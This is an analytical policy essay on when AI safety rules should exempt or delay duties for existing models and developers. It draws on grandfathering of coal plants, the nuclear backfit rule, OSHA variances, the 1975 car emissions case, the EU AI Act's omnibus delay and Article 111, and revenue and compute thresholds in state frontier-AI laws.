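*On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* (Shavell 2008) defends some exemptions without relying on expectations. Changing to a new standard costs money, and a company that met the old one has already achieved part of the benefit. Suppose an old filter prevents 80% of the $100 million of harm that a model would otherwise cause, and a new filter prevents 95%. The old filter costs $18 million and the new one $20 million. A developer buying its first filter should choose the new one, because the extra $2 million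 prevents another $15 million of harm. A developer that already has the old filter would have to spend $20 million to prevent the same $15 million of harm, so it should keep the old one until it needs replacing.

This defence covers only developers that already have a working safeguard. A developer that never bought a filter would prevent $95 million of harm by spending $20 million, so it has no claim to an exemption, no matter how long the law allowed it to operate without one.

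Fairness offers weaker support than one might expect. *Ex Ante/Ex Post*, a law article that takes the fairness objection seriously, argues that governments should sometimes rescue people from the bad results of their own risky choices, but concludes that most changes in the law are not a compelling case for doing so.

Philosophers have given different accounts of which expectations deserve protection. Jeremy Bentham thought the law should respect expectations it had created. John Rawls tied legitimate expectations to just institutions. Brown, in *A Theory of Legitimate Expectations*, proposes instead that the public authority responsible for a decision must itself have led people to expect it. The authority then has an obligation to meet that expectation, although other reasons can outweigh the obligation.

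Green (2019), in *Who should get what when governments change the rules*, argues that governments should make sure people have the time and means to adapt, a middle way between exempting everyone and doing nothing about people's losses. A frontier developer has plenty of means, so this would justify a limited period to prepare but hardly a permanent exemption. It might justify more help for workers whose jobs a rule eliminates.

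Another argument for relief is political: a good law may not pass without it. Kaplow gives the example of taxi owners who paid a lot for their licences and will fight any plan to open the trade to newcomers unless someone compensates them. But he worries that relief can buy off opponents of bad laws as easily as opponents of good ones, and that industries will lobby harder for privileges if they learn that they will be compensated for losing them.

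### Developers that have asked for regulation

Companies that have called for regulation are in an awkward position to argue that they relied on the existing rules, because they can't plausibly claim that the idea of a new law surprised them. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked Congress for speed limits.

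But a developer that asked for one rule may not have expected others. One that proposed public safety frameworks in 2023, for example, may not have foreseen a 60-day wait before it can use a new model for research. Its claim about transition costs is strongest where a rule differs from anything it asked for or legislators had discussed. One company's request is also weak evidence of what its competitors wanted, although they could read the same bills and news reports.

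A developer may also foresee a rule but be unable to afford to prepare for it alone, because rivals that wait can take its business. That may justify some time to prepare, but not an exemption, which would leave the careful developer at the same disadvantage after the law passed.

Under Brown's account, a developer's claim depends on what the responsible authority led it to expect. The Trump administration's refusal to impose a binding limit on the speed of AI development can't create a legitimate expectation about Illinois law, even if a developer built its business on it, because a president has no power to decide what Illinois will require. Published dates are a better basis for a claim. Illinois has told developers that its audits start in January 2028, and a developer that arranged its hiring around that date would have a fair complaint if the state suddenly moved it a year earlier.

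Bentham's view doesn't help developers much either. It protects entitlements that the law has granted, such as ownership of land. A developer that trained a model before any safety law existed had no statutory guarantee that it could go on selling the model without safeguards, because the law had not yet dealt with the matter.

### Coal plants that outlived their exemption

American air pollution law provides an example of an exemption for existing facilities with no end date. In 1977 Congress created New Source Review, a permit programme with strict pollution limits for new and substantially modified plants, and left existing ones out. According to Hsu (2006), people argued at the time that a sudden change would upset the owners' expectations and discourage investment, and that pollution controls were much cheaper to install during construction. The Environmental Law Institute's *Grandfathering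 Coal* (2016) attributes the exemption of power plants to political compromise, which gives some support to the feasibility argument.

The limits on sulphur dioxide effectively required new coal boilers to have a scrubber, a device that removes the gas from the exhaust. A draft of *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) cites official estimates that a scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler costs $25 million to $150 million to install and $0.8 million to $2 million a year to run. Most of the cost was therefore one-off, and owners of old boilers could avoid it by keeping them running.

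Congress expected the exemption to end gradually as plants closed. People then thought a coal plant would last about 30 years, and one senator predicted that most of the plants over 20 years old would close within 5 to 20 years. Yet according to Bialek and colleagues' draft, over 40% of the coal boilers active in 1977 were still running in 2018. The Regulatory Review's *The Tragic Flaw of the Clean Air Act* reports that by 2012 almost 40% of American coal capacity was more than 40 years old.

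The plants' age alone doesn't show that the exemption kept them open, because the original forecasts may have been too low. Better evidence comes from comparing exempt boilers with similar boilers that had to meet the federal limits. Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in the final version of the study, using data on state pollution rules to separate the effects of those rules from the effects of New Source Review. They found that the exemption lowered a boiler's chance of retiring in any given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%, and that exempt boilers ran about 1,150 more hours a year.

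These figures imply a yearly chance of retirement of about 4% without the exemption and 1.6% with it. At constant rates, 44% of boilers would survive another 20 years without the exemption and 72% with it. Bialek-Gregory and colleagues put the damage from the extra sulphur dioxide at up to $2.5 billion a year. The 2022 draft estimated up to $65 billion, so the damage estimate is much less certain than the finding that exempt boilers stayed open longer.

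Owners could also renew their old plants without losing the exemption. A major modification would bring a plant under the new limits, but routine maintenance would not. Congressional Research Service (2003) explains that by the early 1980s utilities could refurbish an old plant well enough to keep it running efficiently. Utilities began to spread this work out to fit their routine maintenance schedules.

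From 2002 the Bush administration allowed more of this work, arguing that it would help the environment. Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, accept that the change encouraged some useful modernisation, since owners might now improve inefficient plants they would otherwise have left alone. But owners might also refurbish plants they would otherwise have replaced with cleaner ones. Nash and Revesz conclude that fairness to owners can't justify exemptions that lack significant limits.

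Huber (2011) warns that in extreme cases an exemption can leave more pollution than if the government had done nothing. For example, ten old plants might emit 10 units each, and without any rule their owners would soon replace them all with plants that emit 6, for a total of 60. If the government limited new plants to 1 unit and exempted the old ones, new plants might become so expensive that owners would replace only two, and total emissions would be 82. If the limit for new plants were 3 units, owners might replace eight, and emissions would fall to 44.

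Revesz and Westfahl Kong (2011) conclude in *Regulatory Change and Optimal Transition Relief* that a government should choose the new standard and the transition relief together. A very strict standard for newcomers achieves little if a generous exemption for existing firms means that hardly any newcomers appear, so a milder standard with a smaller exemption may do more good. A legislature that has already decided to exempt existing AI systems therefore has to consider how that exemption will affect the standard for new ones.

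Competition usually forces a developer to replace a frontier model long before a power plant's boiler would need a new part. Exempting models already on sale is therefore less risky than exempting existing power plants, especially if the exemption has an end date, as the EU's does. But a developer might keep retraining an exempt model and selling it under the same name, much as the utilities kept repairing their plants, so the law would have to specify how much retraining makes a model new. Data centres last longer than models, so exempting existing ones from a security rule would create an incentive much more like the one that kept old coal plants open.

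### The nuclear backfit rule

A nuclear plant can run for decades, during which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) learns about dangers that nobody considered when it approved the design. A backfit is a change to an approved plant, or to how its owner runs it, that results from a new or reinterpreted requirement. The NRC's rule, *Backfitting* in the Code of Federal Regulations, allows it to order backfits but limits the role of cost according to how safe the plant already is.

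The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must require a change to a nuclear plant, whatever the cost, if the plant needs it to provide "adequate protection" to the public. If the plant is already adequately safe, the NRC may require a change only if it would substantially increase protection and the benefit justifies the cost. The NRC's *Backfitting Guidelines* add that cost also doesn't count when a change is needed to bring a plant into line with existing requirements, such as the terms of its licence.

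Cost can still affect how a plant reaches adequate protection. If several methods would work, the owner can usually choose among them, and if the NRC has to prescribe one, it may consider cost. When the NRC weighs the cost of going beyond adequate protection, it counts installation, continuing expenses and plant downtime. It also considers how to schedule the change alongside other regulatory work at the plant.

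The rule is worded this way partly because of a 1987 court decision. A federal appeals court threw out an earlier version because it could have let the NRC consider cost even when deciding what adequate protection required. The NRC issued a clearer rule the following year.

How the NRC classifies a change can determine whether it is adopted. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, the NRC proposed requiring plants to be able to estimate the radiation from several releases at once. The NRC's *Backfitting and Issue Finality Assessment* describes a public comment objecting that the agency had not shown this was necessary for adequate protection, and so owed the industry a full analysis of costs and benefits. The NRC removed the requirement.

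If the backfit rule applied to AI, a developer with inadequate security would have to pay to fix it and could argue only about which sufficient method was cheapest. If the developer's security was already adequate, the regulator would have to show that the improvement was substantial and worth both the $300 million for secure facilities and the $50 million a year.

But the NRC can use this approach because it has licensed every plant and decided what counts as adequate. No American regulator has done the same for frontier models. If a legislature gave developers the right to a cost-benefit analysis before setting a minimum level of safety, that right would protect whatever safeguards they had at the time, including poor ones.

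## What grounds justify more time to comply?

A developer that accepts a safety rule may still object that it can't comply by the deadline. It may face an obstacle outside its control, or it may only mean that complying in time would be expensive. American regulators of workplaces and cars have had to distinguish these cases since the early 1970s.

### Variances from workplace safety rules

A variance lets one firm depart from a rule for a time, usually on conditions. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, an employer can apply for a temporary variance if it can't meet a new standard by the date the standard takes effect. OSHA's *Variance Program* lists the acceptable reasons: the employer can't finish building or altering its premises in time, or it temporarily can't get the technical staff, materials or equipment it needs.

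The employer must apply for a temporary variance before the standard takes effect, so it can't use one to excuse a violation afterwards. It must also show that it is taking every available step to protect its workers in the meantime and has a programme for complying as quickly as possible. An official filing reproduced on omb.report shows that the application must give specific dates for these steps where appropriate. The Act limits the variance to one year, or less if the employer needs less, and OSHA can renew it at most twice.

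Being unable to afford the standard is not a valid reason for a variance. OSHA has already applied its feasibility test to the industry as a whole. An employer that later says it cannot afford to comply is asking for a weaker standard for its own workers, who face the same danger as other employers' workers.

Cost can still matter when a regulator accepts unavailability as a reason for more time. A frontier developer that lacks the computing power to monitor its models can usually rent more at short notice if it pays enough, as Anthropic did in 2026. The regulator therefore has to decide how high the price must be before something counts as unavailable.

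An employer that wants to use a different method indefinitely can apply for a permanent variance. It must prove that its method protects workers at least as well as the standard does. Saving money isn't sufficient grounds here either, but an employer can propose a cheaper method that is equally safe. OSHA can also grant variances to avoid serious impairment of the national defence. If such a variance lasts more than six months, the employer must tell its workers, who can ask for a public hearing. A developer that cites competition with China to avoid a safety rule would be asking for something similar, and a legislature could attach similar conditions.

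### The 1975 deadline for cleaner cars

In 1970 Congress required carmakers to cut hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide from new cars by 90% by the 1975 model year, although nobody had yet built a car that could do it reliably. The EPA could postpone the limits by one year if four conditions held. The delay had to be essential to the public interest or public health. The company had to have made every good-faith effort to comply, and it had to establish that the technology was not available. A study by the National Academy of Sciences and other evidence had to support that conclusion.

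International Harvester, Ford, General Motors and Chrysler applied for the extra year in 1972, and the EPA refused. Of about 500 test cars, only one had met the limits, and nobody had driven a car with a company's complete 1975 control system for 50,000 miles, the distance over which it would have to keep meeting them. The EPA instead predicted emissions at that distance by multiplying a car's emissions at 4,000 miles by a factor for wear. The National Academy had used a factor of 2.5. The EPA used about 0.8 for Ford, which implied that the cars would get cleaner with age. The limit for hydrocarbons was 0.41 grams a mile, so a car that emitted 0.3 grams when nearly new would fail at 50,000 miles by the Academy's factor, with 0.75 grams, and pass by the EPA's, with 0.24.

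The companies sued, and a federal appeals court sent the decision back to the EPA. In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), Leventhal compared the harm from two mistakes. If the EPA wrongly refused the extra year, companies might be unable to sell their 1975 cars, and about one in seven American jobs depended on car production. If it wrongly granted the year, the air would be dirtier than necessary. The National Academy expected that effect to be small, because the 1974 limits already cut hydrocarbons by 80% and carbon monoxide by 69% compared with uncontrolled cars. Leventhal concluded that a wrong refusal would do more harm. The companies had shown with their tests that the technology was probably unavailable, and the EPA could overcome that evidence only by showing that its prediction was reliable.

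George Allen, an EPA official, argued that the agency should refuse the extension because it could correct a wrong refusal later by relaxing the limits, but could do little about a wrong extension once companies had relied on it. Leventhal replied that relaxing the limits late would punish the most advanced company. Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors, and the emission controls of the time made cars perform worse. If General Motors failed to meet the limits in 1974 and the EPA relaxed them, Ford would be left with factories set up to make cleaner cars that drivers liked less.

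Let p be the chance that companies can't comply in time, R the loss from wrongly refusing an extension, and E the loss from wrongly granting one. Granting the extension has the lower expected loss if p is greater than E/(R + E). If a wrong refusal causes four times the loss of a wrong extension, the regulator should grant the extension whenever p is above 20%. If a wrong extension causes nine times the loss of a wrong refusal, p has to be above 90%.

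The balance will often be different for frontier AI. The 1974 limits were already removing most of the pollution, but a law against a new danger may have no earlier standard to fall back on, so an extension leaves the public with whatever protection developers choose to provide. A catastrophe also can't be undone the following year. And a developer denied an extension rarely has to close, because it can keep selling its existing models. These differences make E larger and R smaller, so an AI regulator should usually demand stronger proof than Leventhal did. It could demand less for an extension of a paperwork deadline, which would do little harm.

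Leventhal also suggested a compromise in which the EPA could grant the extra year but set interim limits tighter than those for 1974. Ford itself had proposed limits about half as high as the 1974 ones. The EPA adopted the compromise in April 1973, with stricter interim limits in California, and most American carmakers began fitting catalytic converters, which clean the exhaust, to their 1975 models.

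Leventhal thought a limited "safety valve" made it easier to enforce a strict rule firmly, and he stressed that supporting one year's delay did not mean he would support another. But more delays followed, and the original limits took effect only in 1980 for hydrocarbons and 1981 for carbon monoxide. The interim limits mattered more than expected because cars had to meet them for years.

### Which reasons deserve relief?

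In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including the French AI developer Mistral, asked the European Commission for a two-year pause in the AI Act. They complained of unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex rules. Complaints like these combine several reasons for delay, which a regulator has to separate because they call for different kinds of relief.

| Reason | What the developer should have to show | Relief that fits |
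|---|---|---|
| The required method doesn't exist | Independent experts agree, and it has tried to develop one | More time, with an interim standard |
| The official standard or the testers aren't ready | It has done all the work that doesn't depend on them | More time, up to a fixed final date |
| Two laws conflict | Nothing it could do would satisfy both | An alternative measure |
| Haste would create a risk | A specific danger that a later release would not avoid | More time for the dangerous step, with another safeguard meanwhile |
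| The firm would fail | A cheaper method that is equally safe | That method, but no extra time |
| The firm would earn less | Nothing would be enough | None |

Developers can't meet a standard that requires a method nobody has invented, however much they spend. For example, the top two levels of assurance that Brundage and colleagues describe for AI audits aren't technically feasible yet, so fining developers for failing to reach them would protect nobody.

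But a developer can often comply by not releasing the model. The EPA made a similar point to the carmakers, who had wanted the technology to work across their whole range. The EPA thought it was enough if they could build clean cars to meet "basic demand", and Leventhal was inclined to agree, even if buyers had fewer models to choose from. Most of a frontier developer's customers can likewise keep using its older models, so having no way to make a new one safe is usually a reason to hold it back. Extra time makes more sense for a model that many people already depend on.

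The regulator also needs to know whether the developer really looked for a way to comply. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers, alleging that they had conspired to delay emission controls, and the companies settled. A year later Congress asked the National Academy for an independent study of whether the new limits were achievable. An AI regulator could ask a government testing institute or a university to check a developer's claim that it needs more time.

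A late official standard is a reason to give companies more time, because the government caused the delay and can hardly fine them for not following guidance it hasn't finished. A company that builds its controls early may also have to rebuild them once the standard appears. But a standard is usually only one way to show compliance, and a company can start from the duties in the law itself. Company experts also sit on the committees that write European technical standards, so if an extension had no final date, industry would benefit from those committees' slowness.

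A shortage of outside testers is a reason to postpone the outside test, but not the developer's own tests or documentation. The regulator can send the available testers to the most dangerous models first.

A company that can't obey two laws at once deserves relief, but extra time won't help, because the laws will still conflict when the extension ends. For example, a company may need data on people's ethnicity to find out whether its software discriminates by ethnicity, but EU privacy law mostly forbids it to use such data. The AI Act makes an exception for suppliers of high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending many parts of the Act, extended this exception to other suppliers and users where the data are strictly necessary.

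Many rules that are said to conflict only overlap. A developer that reports an incident within New York's 72 hours has also met California's 15-day deadline, though it may have to fill in two forms. The remedy for this duplication is to let one piece of work satisfy both rules. For example, the omnibus lets the Commission limit AI Act duties where certain EU product laws already give equivalent protection.

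Some industry groups want to go further and leave products such as toys and medical devices to their own safety laws, as Soares (2026) reports in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, replies that those laws contain no safeguards specific to AI. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the AI Act, gives the example of a doll's chatbot telling a child to do something harmful. A regulator should therefore check that the product's safety law covers the same danger before waiving any requirement.

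Haste can also create risks. A developer that lets outsiders examine a model before its secure rooms are ready might make the model easier to steal. In the car case, the National Academy warned that the 1975 controls could make engines stall. Leventhal added that total pollution might rise if drivers disliked the new cars and kept their old ones longer.

The EPA had answered that nobody had given it evidence of a specific safety hazard. It is reasonable to ask AI developers for such evidence too. Often the hurry comes from the launch date rather than the law. If a developer has four weeks to test a model before launch and needs four months, it can launch later. If the secure rooms are unfinished, testers could use the model through a restricted connection in the meantime.

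When a company collapses, people lose their jobs and customers may lose a service they rely on. If the company is only short of cash for a few months, a little extra time to comply could save it. But a company close to bankruptcy has little left to lose from an accident, so it is a bad company to leave without safeguards. Lenders or investors can give it time to pay without making the public bear the risk.

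International Harvester told the EPA that it could not make its light trucks under the 1975 limits. Judge Leventhal refused to exempt it alone, because its rivals' light trucks couldn't meet the limits either and the exemption would have given it an unfair advantage. He ruled that Congress had not meant the limits to cover any company's light trucks. If a rule would close most of an industry, legislators should reconsider it for everyone, because a variance for one firm hides how many others can't comply.

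Regulators may also be unwilling to enforce a deadline against a very large firm. Leventhal observed that the EPA had the power in theory to shut down the car industry but would undoubtedly never use it. A developer whose models run in thousands of hospitals and banks could count on the same reluctance. An interim standard that the regulator is willing to enforce may therefore protect people better than a deadline that everyone expects the regulator to waive.

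Lost profit is the weakest reason to give a developer more time, because nearly every rule reduces somebody's profit. Nothing obliges a developer to spend the money on safety research, even if it says it would have. The developer will also lose about as much if the same rule starts a year later. If its complaint is that the rule doesn't apply to its rivals, the government should apply the rule to them too.

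### The EU's delay for high-risk systems

Under the AI Act, a system is high-risk if it is used for certain sensitive tasks, such as screening job applicants or assessing credit, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products. Duties for the first group, the stand-alone systems, were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to National Law Review, the omnibus came into force on 27 July, six days before that deadline, and moved it to 2 December 2027. The deadline for AI in regulated products moved back a year, to 2 August 2028.

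The European Parliament and Council gave two official reasons for allowing more time. The technical standards that would help companies comply were late, and so were the national authorities and the arrangements for checking systems. These delays had made the burden of compliance "heavier than expected". This is a good reason for some extra time, because Europe's standards bodies had missed their original deadline of April 2025 and companies couldn't make them work faster.

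The Commission's first proposal tied the extra time closely to the reason for it, the lack of adequate standards. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025), a law firm's guide, explains that the duties for stand-alone systems would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that those standards were in place. The proposal also set final dates in December 2027 and August 2028, in case that confirmation never came. William Fry pointed out that nobody knew when the Commission would decide, and it advised companies to keep preparing.

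Parliament and the Council kept only the final dates. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but the delay no longer depends on the missing standards that justified it. Companies will have until December 2027 even if the standards are ready early that year, and if the standards aren't ready by December, companies will have the same reason to ask for another delay.

The European Commission's published figures would exaggerate the savings from delaying the AI Act if quoted as an estimate of them. *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow* (2025) claims that the Commission's proposals could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, but that figure covers the whole digital package, which also changes the rules on privacy, cookies, data sharing and reports of cyberattacks. The same announcement mentions another €150 billion a year, which would come from a digital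 identity tool for companies.

Even a figure for the AI changes alone would combine temporary and recurring savings. The delay saves money only while it lasts, while other changes in the omnibus, such as simpler registration and lighter quality-management rules for smaller firms, save money every year. Only the savings from the delay itself are a reason for it, and they have to be weighed against the lost protection.

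Some of the relief could have come from clearer guidance, which can reduce the cost of complying without leaving anyone unprotected. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) records that businesses and others repeatedly said that, in many cases, they needed clearer explanations more than different rules. The Commission promised guidelines on which systems are high-risk and what their suppliers must do.

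The delay also lacks the conditions that OSHA attaches to a variance. It applies to every supplier, including those that were ready in August 2026, and requires no interim safeguards. Companies that prepared on time have spent their money early, much as Leventhal feared Ford would.

Critics think lobbying explains the delay better than the official reasons do. Soares cites a report by two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which found that 69% of Commission meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16% with non-governmental organisations. These figures show that business groups had more access to the Commission, but the standards really were late. Lobbying might explain why the extra time came without conditions better than it explains the delay itself.

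### Article 111 and the reward for early release

The critics' more serious objection is that some systems already on sale may never have to comply. Article 111 of the AI Act exempts high-risk systems released before the duties start, unless their suppliers later make significant changes to their design. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2030 in any case. Caroli told Soares that a hiring system released before 2 December 2027 "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely" if nobody substantially alters it.

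So when the EU delayed the start date, it also enlarged the exemption. Suppose a supplier launched a hiring tool in September 2026 and sells it unchanged for six years. Under the original timetable, the tool would have had to comply from its first day. Now it is exempt for all six years, not just the 16 months of the delay.

The new date also gives suppliers a reason to launch before it. A hypothetical supplier that plans to launch in February 2028 and faces €300,000 in compliance costs could instead spend €100,000 on overtime, launch in November 2027 and save €200,000. Lagodinsky warned that this incentive is greatest for the riskiest systems, because they have the most obligations. A supplier that skips tests to launch early would be selling a less safe product than if the EU had never promised the rule.

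The exemption may matter less than the critics fear if suppliers update their software often, since a large enough update would end it. Discrimination and privacy law also apply to exempt systems, and cautious employers may insist on a system that meets the Act. But a supplier could put off a useful update to keep its exemption, as American utilities timed repairs to keep old power plants exempt.

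The EU could have given suppliers more time without this reward by moving the duties to December 2027 but leaving the cut-off for the exemption at August 2026. A system released between the two dates would then have had to comply by December 2027, and its supplier would have gained nothing by rushing.

### The timetable for frontier models

None of this postponed the duties on frontier developers. The AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from high-risk systems, and the omnibus did not change the dates for general-purpose models, although the companies that wrote to the Commission in 2025 had wanted a pause for both.

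| Duties | Original start | Start now |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models released from 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine their providers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
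| New bans on AI that makes sexual images of children, or of adults without consent | Not in the original Act | 2 December 2026 |

An independent explainer, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*, says the summary "the AI Act was delayed" is misleading and that the omnibus rolled back nothing already in force. The first point is right, but the second is slightly too strong. Since February 2025, companies had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. The omnibus requires them only to take measures to support that understanding, so it loosens the duty rather than delaying it.

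The extra time for older frontier models ends in August 2027 whether or not providers have changed the model, so it is much closer to a variance than to Article 111's exemption for high-risk systems. It therefore gives providers less reason to rush a release before the cut-off than a lasting exemption would. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the cut-off, so it apparently didn't think the extra two years were worth hurrying for, though one release is weak evidence.

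Developers replace frontier models so quickly that some may withdraw their older models before the deadline without ever making them comply. The deadline will matter most for older models that businesses have built into their own products and don't want to replace.

### Starting a rule when AI can do the compliance work

In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) suggest that a rule take effect when technology reaches a certain point, instead of on a fixed date. They expect AI systems to take over much of the work of compliance, such as running safety tests, watching for incidents and writing reports. A legislature could therefore pass a law now with an "automatability trigger", under which the duties begin only once AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply. The two lawyers generally disagree about how much to regulate AI, and they offer the trigger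 as something both sides might accept.

One example is an imaginary law against exporting the weights of certain AI models without permission. It would cover models that took more than $10 million of computing to train and that could either make someone without advanced training 50% more likely to succeed in engineering a pathogen or halve the cost of doing so. Human experts do much of the testing for these capabilities today, which a large developer can afford but a smaller one may not be able to.

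The law would take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test existed. The test would have to wrongly flag no more than 1% of harmless models and miss no more than 1% of dangerous ones. It would also have to cost at most $10,000 per model, be available to every company on fair terms, and produce a summary that a person could check. All the numbers are illustrative.

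The trigger would cap what each developer pays for the test, whereas a threshold based on computing power is only meant to put the cost on companies that can afford it. Software companies would also know from the trigger that a market was coming. Some costs would remain, because an AI agent can't guard a data centre in person or replace testing that requires human judgement. An agent can't shorten a fixed waiting period either, so a trigger would make little sense for Amodei's proposed 60-to-90-day wait.

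The main weakness is that models may gain dangerous abilities before compliance becomes cheap. In the example, a model that helps amateurs make pathogens could appear two years before a reliable $10,000 test for such models. The law would not yet apply during those two years, when the public most needed it. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that a trigger could start a rule too late, and they conclude that the trigger's appeal depends on whether legislators worry more about acting too early or too late.

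The condition would also be hard to verify. To be 95% confident that a test misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, an evaluator would have to try it on about 300 models known to be dangerous and find that it missed none. There are probably far fewer than 300 such models. An honest Secretary might never be able to confirm that the condition had been met, and one who disliked the law could use the same uncertainty as an excuse. O'Keefe and Frazier mention in a footnote that a working test would also create a danger, because someone who wanted a model that could design pathogens could train it to score highly on the test.

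A legislature could reduce the risk of the duties starting too late by setting a latest start date, as the Commission did when it tied the high-risk duties to the arrival of standards. The legislature could also start the duties immediately if a developer or an outside tester found the dangerous ability in any model. Developers would then have to pay for testing by human experts until a cheaper method existed.

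## Should smaller developers be exempt?

Suppose a safety law makes every developer spend $2 million a year on a framework, reports and an audit. That is 10% of a $20 million budget but 0.02% of a $10 billion one. The small developer loses a much larger share of what it could have spent on its product, and it may decide not to build the model at all.

Only fixed costs burden small developers disproportionately. If monitoring adds 20% to computing bills, small and large companies face the same proportional increase. A waiting period costs each company roughly in proportion to its sales, though a start-up may run out of cash before the wait ends. Small size is therefore a better reason for relief from paperwork and audits than from monitoring or delay.

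The danger depends mostly on what the model can do. If a $2 million safeguard prevents $10 million of expected harm to outsiders, it is worth the money regardless of who made the model. Some harms grow with the number of users. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice, for example, will hurt fewer people if fewer people use it. But a terrorist needs access to only one capable model to cause a disaster, and the state laws on frontier AI were written for disasters of that kind. Liability is also a weaker deterrent for a small company, which has less to lose in court.

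### What each threshold removes

Legislators have used several measures to decide which developers a rule covers. The table shows what a developer gains by staying below the threshold for each.

| Threshold | Duties removed | Duties that remain |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million revenue (California, New York, Illinois) | Safety framework, summaries of risk assessments; also New York's register and fee, and Illinois's audit | In California and New York, a basic report on each frontier model and reports of serious incidents |
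| 10^26 training operations (the same states) | All frontier duties | None |
| 10^25 training operations (EU) | Evaluating and reducing systemic risk, reporting incidents, securing the model | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data |
| $100 million training cost (California's vetoed SB 1047, alongside 10^26 operations) | All duties on the model's developer | None |

California's basic report is short. It lists the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, languages, types of output and intended uses, and any restrictions on use. Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that New York requires the same report and also exempts universities doing academic research.

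California's remaining duties on smaller developers are weaker than they look. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), the bill's civil penalty applies when a *large* frontier developer breaks the rules. A smaller developer that hid a serious incident would also break the law, but the state would probably need another statute to fine it.

The EU also eases the rules for small firms but keeps their main duties. Firms with fewer than 250 staff and modest turnover that supply high-risk systems can file simpler documentation and face lower maximum fines, but their systems must meet the same safety requirements. The 2026 omnibus extended much of this relief to somewhat larger firms. For general-purpose models, the AI Act's preamble calls for simpler ways for small providers to comply.

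### How California narrowed SB 53

The final amendments to SB 53, made in September 2025, reduced both the number of companies it covered and what it required of them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis, lists the changes and gives a single reason for all of them, "to address opposition concerns".

| | Earlier version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
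| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
| Independent audits | From 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Who can change the definition of a covered developer | The Attorney General | The legislature, on advice from the Department of Technology |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees |

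Of these changes, only the higher revenue threshold was aimed at smaller companies. It helps only those that earn between $100 million and $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and there are probably very few of them. The other changes mostly helped large developers. A company with $500 million in revenue now risks losing 0.2% of that revenue for a violation. Before the changes, it might have risked 2%.

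The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in an earlier analysis that the audit requirement would start in 2030 to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow. That was a good reason to delay the audits but not to drop them, as the final bill did, because it would no longer have applied once there were enough auditors.

Three trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, objected to the revenue threshold itself. They told the committee that the law should apply based on a model's risk rather than its developer's size, because small companies can also build dangerous models. The argument is sound, though large companies may like it because it would burden their smaller rivals. Governor Newsom made a similar argument when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, warning that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the largest ones. A year later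 he signed SB 53, which keeps SB 1047's compute threshold and gives companies with less revenue lighter duties.

Anthropic supported the bill and defended its exemptions. It told the committee that smaller companies are less likely to develop powerful models and shouldn't bear unnecessary burdens. The claim about likelihood will become weaker if powerful models get cheaper to build.

### Regulating the company or the model

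Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should regulate large developers as companies instead of regulating particular models. As an illustration, they suggest covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year or plans to this year.

They doubt that training compute measures danger well. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model trained to reason before answering. Training it almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations, yet it beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Part of its ability came from computing power used while it answered questions, which a training threshold doesn't count. A developer can also run dozens of small models together, and the group may be more dangerous than any one of the models.

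Some risks come from the developer rather than from a particular model. A spy might steal a developer's secret training method, or a hostile employee might sabotage its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare developers to banks, where a failure of management can quickly make a safe product risky. The United States regulates banks largely as institutions but approves medicines one at a time, because a pill rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

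Regulating companies rather than individual models also avoids some arguments about definitions. If the law requires a report on every "new model", someone has to decide whether a heavily retrained model is new. A company could instead report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it has found in its models, and report major decisions in between.

Spending is a better measure than revenue for a young company. A start-up that spends $2 billion on research before it sells anything would count as small under the state laws, because it has no revenue, but it would be well above Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold. The state laws also lag behind growth, because they use the previous calendar year's revenue. A developer that earned $400 million in 2026 and $4 billion in 2027 would count as small until January 2028.

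The proposal's weakness is that a company spending $50 million a year would be exempt no matter how dangerous its model is. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that covering large companies may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread widely, and they admit they don't have a very good answer for developers behind the frontier. They recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure against misuse of AI.

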